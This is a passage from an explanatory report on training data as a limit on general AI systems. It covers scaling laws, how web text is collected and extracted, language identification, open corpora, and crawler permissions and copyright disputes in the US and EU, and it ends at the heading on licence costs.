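# Training data as a limit on general AI systems: collection, filtering and supply

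## What training data is and how it can limit a model

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. For a general AI system, one that handles many kinds of task, the examples are mostly text and computer code, along with images, recorded actions and practice tasks that a program or a person can mark. Most such systems are built around a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, billions of them in current models, and training changes them a little at a time so that the predictions fit the examples better. The model's abilities in subjects such as chemistry or French have to come from the data, because nobody writes them in by hand, so the size and content of the collection matter a great deal.

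### Tokens and loss

A language model reads text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses 0.8 English words per token as a rule of thumb. Most developers choose the tokens by byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (in English, roughly letters) and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 4.57 bytes per English token with the 128,000-entry vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models.

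Loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The loss on the sentence is the average of this value over all the predicted tokens. With invented numbers, if the model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like", the three losses are 3.91, 1.61 and 4.61, and their mean is 3.38. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, the mean falls to 2.91. Loss never reaches zero over a large body of text, because many different words can follow a phrase such as "I really like".

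### The stages of training

Developers usually train a model in three stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes the data used in each stage in unusual detail.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute. The model starts with no knowledge and learns to predict the next token of a corpus, the body of data assembled for it. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller and more carefully chosen corpus, which for this model was about 1.9 trillion tokens weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. In this stage the developers also increased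 the amount of text the model can take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and finish tasks, and it uses different data from earlier training. The K2-Horizon team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of the model in fields such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each version acted in an environment (a sandboxed computer, a search engine, a simulated user), a grader scored the outcome, and training shifted the model towards the attempts that scored well. The scarce inputs are tasks and graders, since the model generates its own attempts. The team then merged the specialists and trained the merged model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

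The proportions vary a good deal between developers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compiles the counts for two smaller open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Mid-training tokens | Post-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (demonstrations only) |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
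| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |

According to Raschka, a model gains knowledge in pretraining, and post-training lets it access that knowledge. If that is roughly right, a shortage of text for pretraining and a shortage of graded tasks for post-training will limit a model in different ways, and a surplus of one may not make up for a lack of the other.

### The 2022 scaling law

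Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The formula C ≈ 6ND approximates this well, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

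The best-known account of what this spending buys comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with a formula of the kind now called a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however much data the model sees. The third is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

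The formula is most useful for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. At fixed compute, a developer who doubles the model has to halve the data. Earlier advice was to spend extra compute mostly on size, so that ten times the compute meant a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by comparing Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, with the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and about the same compute. The formula gives Gopher a model term of 0.052 and a data term of 0.251, and Chinchilla 0.083 and 0.163. Chinchilla's model term is about 0.03 worse, but its data term is about 0.09 better. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects,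 against Gopher's 60.0%.

With the same constants, the data term at 15 trillion tokens is 410.7/(15 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.084. At 300 trillion, Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable public text that people have written, it is about 0.036. Each doubling of the data cuts the term by about 18%, so each lowers the loss by less than the last and requires twice as much new text. The whole twentyfold increase lowers the loss by 0.048. This is small beside 1.69, but because loss is a logarithm, it means that the model assigns, on (geometric) average, about 5% more probability to each correct token, and that gain compounds over a program of several thousand tokens. The effect on useful skill is harder to determine because loss does not measure success at tasks, although Raschka finds it striking how well the two still correlate.

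### What later work has changed

These figures come from a formula fitted to past results, and the example extrapolates far beyond them. 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the largest training set used to fit the formula, and 300 trillion is 600 times. The original constants were also inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the law. They found that the original paper had rounded the data exponent too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer. Their version has E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the data term falls by 22% with each doubling of the data, and is 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion. The gain from twenty times more text is then 0.021, less than half the gain calculated with the original constants.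 Estimates of how much more data would help should therefore state which constants they use.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the formula. The formula's published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods in the same paper, but the corrected constants imply about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the best ratio stayed near 20 under every interpretation. They then deliberately introduced errors into the counts. Proportional errors changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count, or biasing the counts for small and large models in opposite directions, made the ratio change as compute grew.

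Limisiewicz and colleagues argue for measuring the ratio of training data to parameters in bytes rather than tokens. Across 988 models whose tokens held different amounts of text, the best ratio was nearly constant in bytes but not in tokens. A developer whose tokens hold more text should therefore use fewer of them per parameter, and the figure of 20 tokens per parameter partly reflects the tokenizers in use when it was estimated.

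A more consequential revision changes how the two terms combine. The 2022 Chinchilla form adds them, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is tiny or huge. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the terms left an error about three times larger than a form in which the bigger term dominates. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a coupled law of this type, reports mostly smaller prediction errors than the Chinchilla form. Both papers used small models (the largest in Huang and colleagues' paper has 778 million parameters), but the idea is plausible. If it holds at scale, more data helps little when the model is too small to make use of it, and more parameters help little when there is too little text to train on.

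When D exceeds the size of the corpus, developers reuse text, and each full pass through the corpus is called an epoch. Chinchilla's training covered its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but only about an eighth of its GitHub code. The 2022 law assumes an unlimited supply of unseen tokens, as Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) point out in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. It needs changing once repeated text makes up much of the training.

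### Why developers go past the optimum

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a given training budget. This definition excludes the cost of running the model after training, which rises with the model's size and recurs with every user. Developers therefore overtrain, which means they train a smaller model on far more data than the compute-optimal amount. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as using extra training compute to make the model cheaper to run.

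Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than they did in 2020. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-3, from 2020, at about 1.7 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla at 20 and Llama 3 8B at about 1,875. Huang and colleagues checked 257 models whose developers state both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Among models that use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 billion to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 billion to 100 billion.

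The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, over 3,000 per parameter. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have suited a model of about 87 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. The developers used nearly thirteen times as much data to get a model about a thirteenth of the size, which is cheaper to run. Much of the current demand for text comes from developers making this choice to save money later. A developer short of text could partly reverse it by training larger models on less.

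### Too little, too noisy, or missing

So far, D has stood for tokens of fixed, decent quality. A real corpus may have too little text (quantity), contain too much text that is garbled or wrong (quality), or leave out whole subjects and skills (coverage).

Scaling formulas can partly account for data quality. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add a factor Q, which is 1 for clean and representative data and smaller otherwise, so that a noisy corpus behaves like a smaller clean one. For sorting items into two classes with a random 10% of the labels wrong, their theory predicts that the effective sample size is multiplied by (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 0.64, a loss of more than a third. When they corrupted translation and web text to seven degrees and trained small models on the results, loss rose predictably with the corruption, though moderate corruption did less harm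 than one might expect. Artificial noise is more regular than the flaws in real web pages, so the exact exponents probably do not carry over. The direction of the effect agrees with the remark of Hoffmann and colleagues that larger datasets would probably help only if they were of high quality.

The formula handles coverage much less well. Subramanyam and colleagues include it in the same Q as noise, repetition and machine-written text, but an average can hide a gap almost completely. Suppose that a subject makes up 0.1% of the test text, and that adding the right documents would cut the model's loss on it from 4 to 2, a large improvement for anyone who works in that subject. The overall loss would fall by only 0.002, whereas doubling a 15-trillion-token corpus would, by the published constants, lower it by 0.015. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore choose the doubling.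 But adding another trillion tokens of English web pages, for example, increases quantity and does almost nothing for a language or a trade that those pages never discuss.

### What makes data a bottleneck

Data is a bottleneck when an extra dollar spent on data would improve the model more than a dollar spent on chips or research. Running out of a source of text is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A laboratory might use up every public web page and still gain more from buying chips, if training a larger model or making repeated passes over the same text helped more than new data would.

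Qin and colleagues similarly divide single training runs into compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound, according to which resource is keeping the loss from falling. By the published constants, doubling the data of the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model would lower its loss by 0.013, while doubling its parameters, which takes the same training compute, would lower it by 0.038. The corrected constants widen the gap. The model is therefore limited more by its parameter count than by its 22 trillion tokens of training data, and its developers kept it small on purpose.

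Spending is a rough indicator of whether data is limiting the industry as a whole. In its analysis of the text supply, Epoch AI observed that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected the balance to reverse if data became the bottleneck. This test is sensible but can miss a real shortage, because a laboratory cannot spend much on data that nobody has produced or is willing to sell. Whether data is the bottleneck may also depend on the stage of training. A developer with more web text than it has the compute to process may have hardly any graded tasks in, say, contract law, and to improve that skill it should spend any additional money on people who can write them.

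## Collecting text from the web, books, papers and code

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus comes from web pages. Before a model can learn from a page, a program has to find its address, download it, separate the writing from the menus and advertisements, and identify its language. Text lost at these steps is hard to recover, because later filters can only choose among the documents that reach them. PDFs, books, code and speech need different treatment, and ordinary web crawling misses much of them.

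### Choosing which pages to fetch

Common Crawl is a non-profit that has archived part of the web regularly since 2007 and gives the copies away. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts the archive at about 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes. The November 2026 release has 2.2 billion pages.

A crawler downloads pages, collects the links in them and adds any new addresses to its list. The list grows faster than the crawler can work through it, so the operator has to choose which pages to download. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work at Common Crawl, describe how it chooses in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from each site and favours sites with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a site can be reached through links from other sites. To calculate it, one counts the links needed to reach the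 site from each other site and adds up the reciprocals of those counts. A thousand sites that link to it directly add 1,000 to its score, while a thousand that are four links away add only 250. The crawler may therefore rarely or never visit a good website that few others link to.

Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (named sites such as en.wikipedia.org), or about 53 pages per host. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive. Common Crawl (2026) explains in a post on coverage that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. A page missing from one month's crawl may therefore still be in an earlier one. Nagel (2023), a Common Crawl engineer, calls the results "sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl" in a set of slides titled *Common Crawl*.

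Paris and colleagues tried to work out what kind of sample of the web Common Crawl takes, using a method related to the way ecologists count animals by marking, releasing and recapturing them. Suppose each crawl fetches a random fraction c of existing pages, and a fraction α of pages survives from one crawl to the next. The share of one crawl's pages that reappears t crawls later should then be c × α^t. With invented values of 0.4 for c and 0.95 for α, this is 38% at the next crawl and 22% after twelve crawls. The values of c and α also predict how fast the total number of distinct pages grows with each crawl. Fitting the two predictions separately to Common Crawl's domain-level records for 2020 to 2025 gave conflicting values, so the sampling cannot be uniform. A model with a permanent core that every crawl fetches and a changing remainder that each crawl samples fitted much better, though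 not perfectly.

Another month of crawling collects a lot of text that the archive already has. According to Nagel, Common Crawl had captured 240 billion pages from only 70 billion different addresses by early 2023. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gathered 184.9 billion documents from the crawls of 2013 to 2024 and found that 41.4 billion had distinct text.

Hall writes that the large AI companies seem to have moved to their own crawlers, while openly documented models such as Nvidia's Nemotron still get most of their pretraining text from public collections like Common Crawl. He also cites the network company Cloudflare's finding that more than half of crawler traffic is now for AI. A private crawler can go deeper into a site than Common Crawl's limits allow and return more often, unless the site's owner blocks it. The companies publish little about what they fetch, so it is hard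 to say how much larger or better their collections are.

### From the raw page to plain text

Common Crawl distributes each crawl in three formats (summarised in *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026). WARC files hold the server's raw response, including the page's HTML code. WAT files hold metadata, and WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted. For August 2026, the compressed WARC files take up 84.8 TiB and the WET files 5.8 TiB, so a builder who starts from WET downloads about a fifteenth as much data and doesn't need to extract the text.

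Several early corpora used Common Crawl's WET files, which contain text already extracted from web pages. Most builders now go back to the raw pages, because WET text keeps menus and other boilerplate. *MoganBert-TR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) gives this reason for avoiding WET text in its Turkish corpus. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result from DCLM, a 2024 project that compared ways of preparing web text. Models trained on text from either of two other extractors scored at least 2.5 points higher on the MMLU exam than models trained on WET text. Builders can get the raw pages they need without downloading the whole crawl. Yılmaz and colleagues found the Turkish pages in Common Crawl's index, which records where each page sits inside the WARC files of raw pages, and requested only those ranges of bytes.

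An extractor identifies which blocks of the HTML are the page's main content. One widely used program, jusText, classifies each block by its length, the proportion of its text that sits inside links, and how many common words such as "the" and "of" it contains. These rules remove a row of menu items, which is short and consists of links, but they can also remove a table of rainfall figures or a block of Python, which has few common words. Trafilatura, another rule-based program, is designed to keep lists, tables and comments, and Resiliparse uses simpler rules that run faster.

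Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran all three programs on the same raw pages, applied identical filters to the output, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the results. They also collected pages rich in tables or code, extracted the text with each program, and added it to the training data of further models.

| Extractor | Tokens left after filtering | General language tests | Questions about tables | Writing code |
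|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 193 billion | 42.6 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| Trafilatura | 135 billion | 41.9 | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 124 billion | 41.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 |

The differences on general tests are probably noise, which may be why builders have treated the choice of text extractor as minor, but the differences on tables are real. A model that saw none of the table-rich pages scored 1.1, so adding those pages barely helped with jusText, which usually deletes tables. On code, jusText did worse than leaving out the code-rich pages (22.5).

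The extractors also differed in which pages survived the filters. Only 39% of the surviving pages passed the filters with more than one extractor. Pooling the pages from all three gave 283 billion tokens, 47% more than Resiliparse alone, with no loss on the general tests. Somewhat looser filters raised the gain to 71%, although a second round of deduplication would remove some of it. A developer short of text can therefore get more by running several extractors on pages it has already downloaded.

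Gowtham and colleagues got a different ranking when they compared extractors before applying their main filters. Trafilatura took seven times as long as Resiliparse and yielded fewer English tokens (35.5 billion against 54.6 billion), but the small model trained on its output scored higher (0.433 against 0.409). This is probably because a strict extractor removes some of the text that the filters would otherwise remove, so its advantage mostly disappears once the filters have run.

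A language model can also extract the text. Ma and colleagues built MinerU-HTML, in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block of a page as "main" or "other". Because the model only selects blocks, it cannot add text that isn't on the page. Running it on all roughly 300 billion HTML documents in Common Crawl would cost too much, but most sites build their pages from templates. The team therefore groups similar pages, runs the model on one page from each group and turns its labels into rules for the rest, so the model processes only 0.4% of the pages.

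On the team's own benchmark, MinerU-HTML scored 0.82 and Trafilatura 0.64 on a measure that penalises both missing text and leftover boilerplate. On *WCXB* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar measure, the scores were much closer, at 0.827 and 0.791. Models trained on MinerU-HTML's output averaged 50.8% across 13 tests, compared with 49.7% for Trafilatura's. This 1.1-point gap is small, given that repeated runs of one recipe varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points in Li, Gardner and colleagues' experiments, though those used other tests and smaller models. The stronger reason for better extraction is that it preserves tables, formulas and code, which general averages hardly reflect.

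### Identifying the language

The next program labels each document with a language. The usual choice is a small fastText classifier called lid.176, which breaks a text into words and short runs of letters and outputs a probability for each of 176 languages. Builders then set a probability threshold for keeping a document. Li, Zhou and colleagues kept documents with an English probability above 0.5, while Gowtham and colleagues required 0.65. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large open model from Reflection, describes using lid.176 to separate English from everything else and then a second classifier, GlotLID, to sort the rest.

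The classifier's errors matter little for English but can ruin the corpus for a rare language. If the web has one page in some language for every 10,000 in English, and the classifier mislabels just 0.1% of English pages as that language, it will give that label to ten English pages for every real one. The problem is worse for a language the classifier does not know, since its pages can only get a wrong label or a low score. Common Crawl and several language communities built CommonLID, a benchmark that covers 109 languages, to measure such errors on real web pages.

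### Open corpora from 2019 to 2024

OpenWebText (2019) is an imitation of the unpublished corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. It contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The same year, Google researchers built C4 from the WET files of a single monthly crawl and kept roughly 156 billion tokens. The Pile (2020) was designed for variety, and its 800 gigabytes combine web pages with scientific papers, books, code and video subtitles.

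RefinedWeb (2023) challenged the view, held by most builders at the time, that a good model needed such hand-picked sources because so much of the web is junk. It extracted text from the raw pages with Trafilatura, then filtered and deduplicated it heavily. Ma and colleagues recount that models trained on this web text alone could outperform models trained on curated mixtures with books and technical documents. FineWeb (2024) applied the same approach to many more crawls and reached 15 trillion tokens, well over a thousand times the size of OpenWebText.

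The result is less surprising given that the web contains encyclopaedia articles, tutorials, lecture notes and much published research, and a strict filter keeps far more of these than anyone could pick by hand. But the comparison depends on which tests are used. DCLM-7B, a model trained mostly on filtered web text, nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on general language tests (56.0 against 56.5), but Li, Gardner and colleagues found that it scored 5.0 against Llama's 29.3 on questions about tables. When they replaced the last part of its training with a mixture that was one-fifth table-rich web pages, its score rose to about 22. The web already contained the missing material, but the standard pipeline had not delivered enough of it in usable form.

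### PDFs, books, code and speech

Research papers, manuals and official reports often exist only as PDFs. A PDF records where characters go on a page but not their reading order, and a scanned one is just a set of pictures. Common Crawl also truncated files at 1 MiB until March 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 MiB. Truncation does little harm to web pages, but a PDF's directory of its parts is at the end of the file, so a truncated PDF may be unreadable. Even so, FinePDFs, a corpus Hugging Face released in 2025, has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs.

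Reflection converted its PDFs to text by optical character recognition (OCR). Its software renders each page as an image, and a model that handles both images and text transcribes it, including tables and equations. On a blank or faded page, these models may produce text that is not there or repeat a phrase over and over. Reflection trained a detector that caught 99.3% of severe cases of repetition and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. It finds blank pages by examining the image, because the transcript may look normal. In its experiments, better cleaning of these documents helped about as much as adding more of them, with the largest gains in mathematics and science.

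Books also contain covers, copyright notices and tables of contents, which do not belong in the corpus. Ordinary OCR programs, which recognise headings by font size and position, cannot reliably pick these out. Yılmaz and colleagues met this problem when they processed Turkish books and theses, and used a model that transcribes the page and labels its parts in one step. In 2025, Harvard's library released a corpus of carefully edited prose with 242 billion tokens from nearly a million scanned volumes, but this is less than a fiftieth of the size of FineWeb.

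Code comes mainly from public repositories, such as those on GitHub, where model builders can collect whole programs instead of the fragments that appear in tutorials. Reflection removed files with restrictive licences and, when identical files occurred in several projects, kept the copy from the most popular one. It also converted notebooks, which are documents that mix code, notes and results, into plain scripts and dropped the results.

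Transcribed speech adds relatively little to the total supply of tokens. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk is about 9,000 words, or 11,000 tokens at roughly 0.8 words per token. A million hours of transcribed video would therefore yield about 11 billion tokens, only slightly more than OpenWebText. Transcripts are probably still worth collecting because they include things people say aloud but seldom write down.

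### What one developer collected in 2026

Few developers disclose their raw inputs, so the Beam figures are useful. Reflection started with 245 billion raw HTML pages from third-party providers and a selected part of Common Crawl, equal to 110 of Common Crawl's monthly crawls at their present size. It wrote its own extractor because the open ones often corrupted or dropped mathematics and code. It then removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. After further deduplication and filtering, and with the repositories and PDFs added, the pretraining corpus had the following contents.

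| Category | Unique tokens |
|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 trillion |
| Web text in other languages | 1.7 trillion |
| Code | 3.6 trillion |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 trillion |
| Other | 0.2 trillion |
| Total | 13.7 trillion |

The categories are based on subject as well as source, so web pages about programming count as code. Reflection calls PDFs a large fraction of the corpus but does not count them separately. Even if every token had come from the web, the corpus would average only 56 tokens, or about 45 words, per raw page collected.

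## Permission, copyright and the price of data

A page that anyone with a browser can read may still be off limits to AI developers. Its owner may have asked crawlers to stay away, blocked them, put the text behind a subscription, or chosen to sell the right to use it. Since 2023, many owners have done at least one of these things because of AI. Some of these measures stop crawlers, and some create a legal risk for developers. The most common measure, asking crawlers to stay away, does neither in much of the world.

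### What stops a crawler

The most common barrier is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The owner identifies crawlers by name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler and CCBot for Common Crawl's. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the large AI companies now use separate names for training, search and fetching a page at a user's request. An owner can therefore refuse training and still let the site appear in AI search results.

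Crawlers can ignore a site's robots.txt file, since its rules "are not a form of access authorization", according to the standard that defines them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites experiments from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. Even then, if a site blocks OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but lets ChatGPT fetch pages for users, its text can end up in chat logs that a developer might train on.

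| Barrier | Can a crawler get past it? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Yes, by ignoring it | Little by itself in the US; in the EU it can reserve the owner's rights |
| Blocking by the server or network | Only if it disguises itself | Evasion may break the US ban on circumventing access controls |
| Paywall | Not if the server withholds the text; easily if the page only hides it | As for blocking, plus the subscriber's contract |
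| Terms of service | Yes | A contract, if the crawler's operator accepted it |
| Pay-per-crawl | Not without paying or a disguise | As for blocking; payment buys access, and the terms decide what else |

Courts are still deciding how far the ban on circumvention reaches. Canadian news publishers included circumvention claims in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

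Pay-per-crawl is the newest of these barriers. Cloudflare is testing a system in which a crawler that requests a page receives a price and the web's standard "payment required" code, 402. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes the market as immature. He also sees permission being granted for some uses but not others. For example, an academic publisher let AI research products retrieve passages from selected books but not train on them. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a common protocol for consent and payment, so that crawlers would not have to negotiate with each site separately.

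### How much of the web is restricted

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from, made the first large audit. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied 14,000 web domains behind three open corpora, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt and terms. They counted a domain as restricted if it fully blocked at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers. Restricted domains held about 1% of the corpora's tokens in mid-2023 and 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service restricted 45–55% of all tokens, but most crawlers don't follow them.

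Any single developer faced fewer restrictions than these totals suggest. In the largest domains of C4, site owners had blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Common Crawl from 13.3% and Google's AI crawler from 9.8%.

Later figures depend heavily on which sites the researchers counted. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found GPTBot fully blocked on 10.6% of the million most visited sites and 25.2% of the top thousand. The figure was 34.2% for news outlets overall, 55.4% for those rated highly factual and 3.7% for those rated low on factuality. Rates are much lower among ordinary sites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five EU countries in October 2026 and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Mehri and colleagues found that 3.2% of 569 start-up sites blocked a training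 crawler.

Few website owners block crawlers, but those who do publish a disproportionate share of careful reporting. So far the effect on training corpora looks small. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Over roughly the same period, the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

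An opt-out doesn't always reflect a decision by the site's owner. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs to one online-shop platform, Shoptet, which disallows training by default and appears to have added the opt-out to its shops' files in August or September 2026. Without Shoptet, the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Where a platform opts out by default, 60–95% of its sites opt out, but where owners have to switch the opt-out on, at most 2.1% do. A few software companies could therefore opt many small sites in or out of training by changing a default setting.

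### The dispute over Common Crawl

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt at the moment it visits a page, and keeps the copy if the owner later changes the rules. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. More than 20% of the tokens came from domains that had blocked its crawler from those same pages by August 2025. (Their sample covered only popular sites, where blocking is more common.)

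Publishers object to the presence of subscription journalism in Common Crawl's archive. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive held large numbers of articles from paywalled news sites. Common Crawl replied that its crawler does not log in to sites or evade restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because some sites send the whole article to every visitor and then hide it with a script that runs in the browser. A crawler that doesn't run scripts receives the full text.

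Open-data researchers such as Longpre and colleagues point out that blocking meant for AI companies also cuts off academics and archives. The blocking probably favours incumbents too, because a company that copied a site in 2022 still has the text, while a newcomer that respects today's rules cannot collect it.

Blocking also distorts research on how common blocking is. Lawenda compared a random sample of all registered Slovak domains with those on Common Crawl's list. He found that using the list underestimates the opt-out rate by about a third, because sites that refuse the crawler rarely get onto it.

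### Copyright in the United States

Training involves copying, and copying a protected work normally needs permission. US developers rely on fair use, an exception that courts assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Developers argue that a model turns its sources into something new, while copyright owners answer that it uses their work to produce content that competes with it.

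In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision rested on its own facts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not shown enough harm to the market for their books, and warned that other developers could lose if plaintiffs brought better evidence.

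Anthropic settled the piracy claims in *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Mills reports that the settlement received approval in July 2026. It covered past copying but did not license future training. Because the claims concerned how the company had obtained the books, the settlement gives developers a strong reason to buy their copies, but it leaves largely open whether they must also buy permission to train.

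The first appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, when the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected Ross Intelligence's fair-use defence. Ross had used summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing legal search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the product was not generative AI. Ross's lawyer had told the judges at a hearing that the lower court's decision "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026).

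Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Mills reads it as ending fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026) also reads it broadly in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* is more cautious, since the court emphasised that this was not a generative AI case. The narrower reading seems safer for now, because the decision binds federal courts in only a few states and most of the large generative AI cases are elsewhere, in California and New York.

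The main disagreement is over whether lost licence fees count as harm to a work's market. Both California judges rejected this claim as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission. If other courts accept it, every licence a developer signs will become evidence that it should have paid for the other works it used. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), US courts had not settled the question as of 5 November 2026.

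### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

What counts as a valid reservation remains unclear. In Lawenda's survey of the case law, a Budapest court accepted robots.txt as an objection in a case about a search engine, while an Amsterdam court found a file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court said it was disputed whether a statement in ordinary language is enough. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in that case for September 2026 but had not ruled by October. The EU's Court of Justice also had not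 decided by then *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a case on whether the mining exception covers the training of language models at all. It is also unsettled whether a platform's default, like Shoptet's, counts as the owner's decision.

The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers name the main datasets and the most heavily scraped domains. The summary will help a large newspaper discover that a model was trained on its site, but it won't let a novelist check for a particular book.

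### What licences cost

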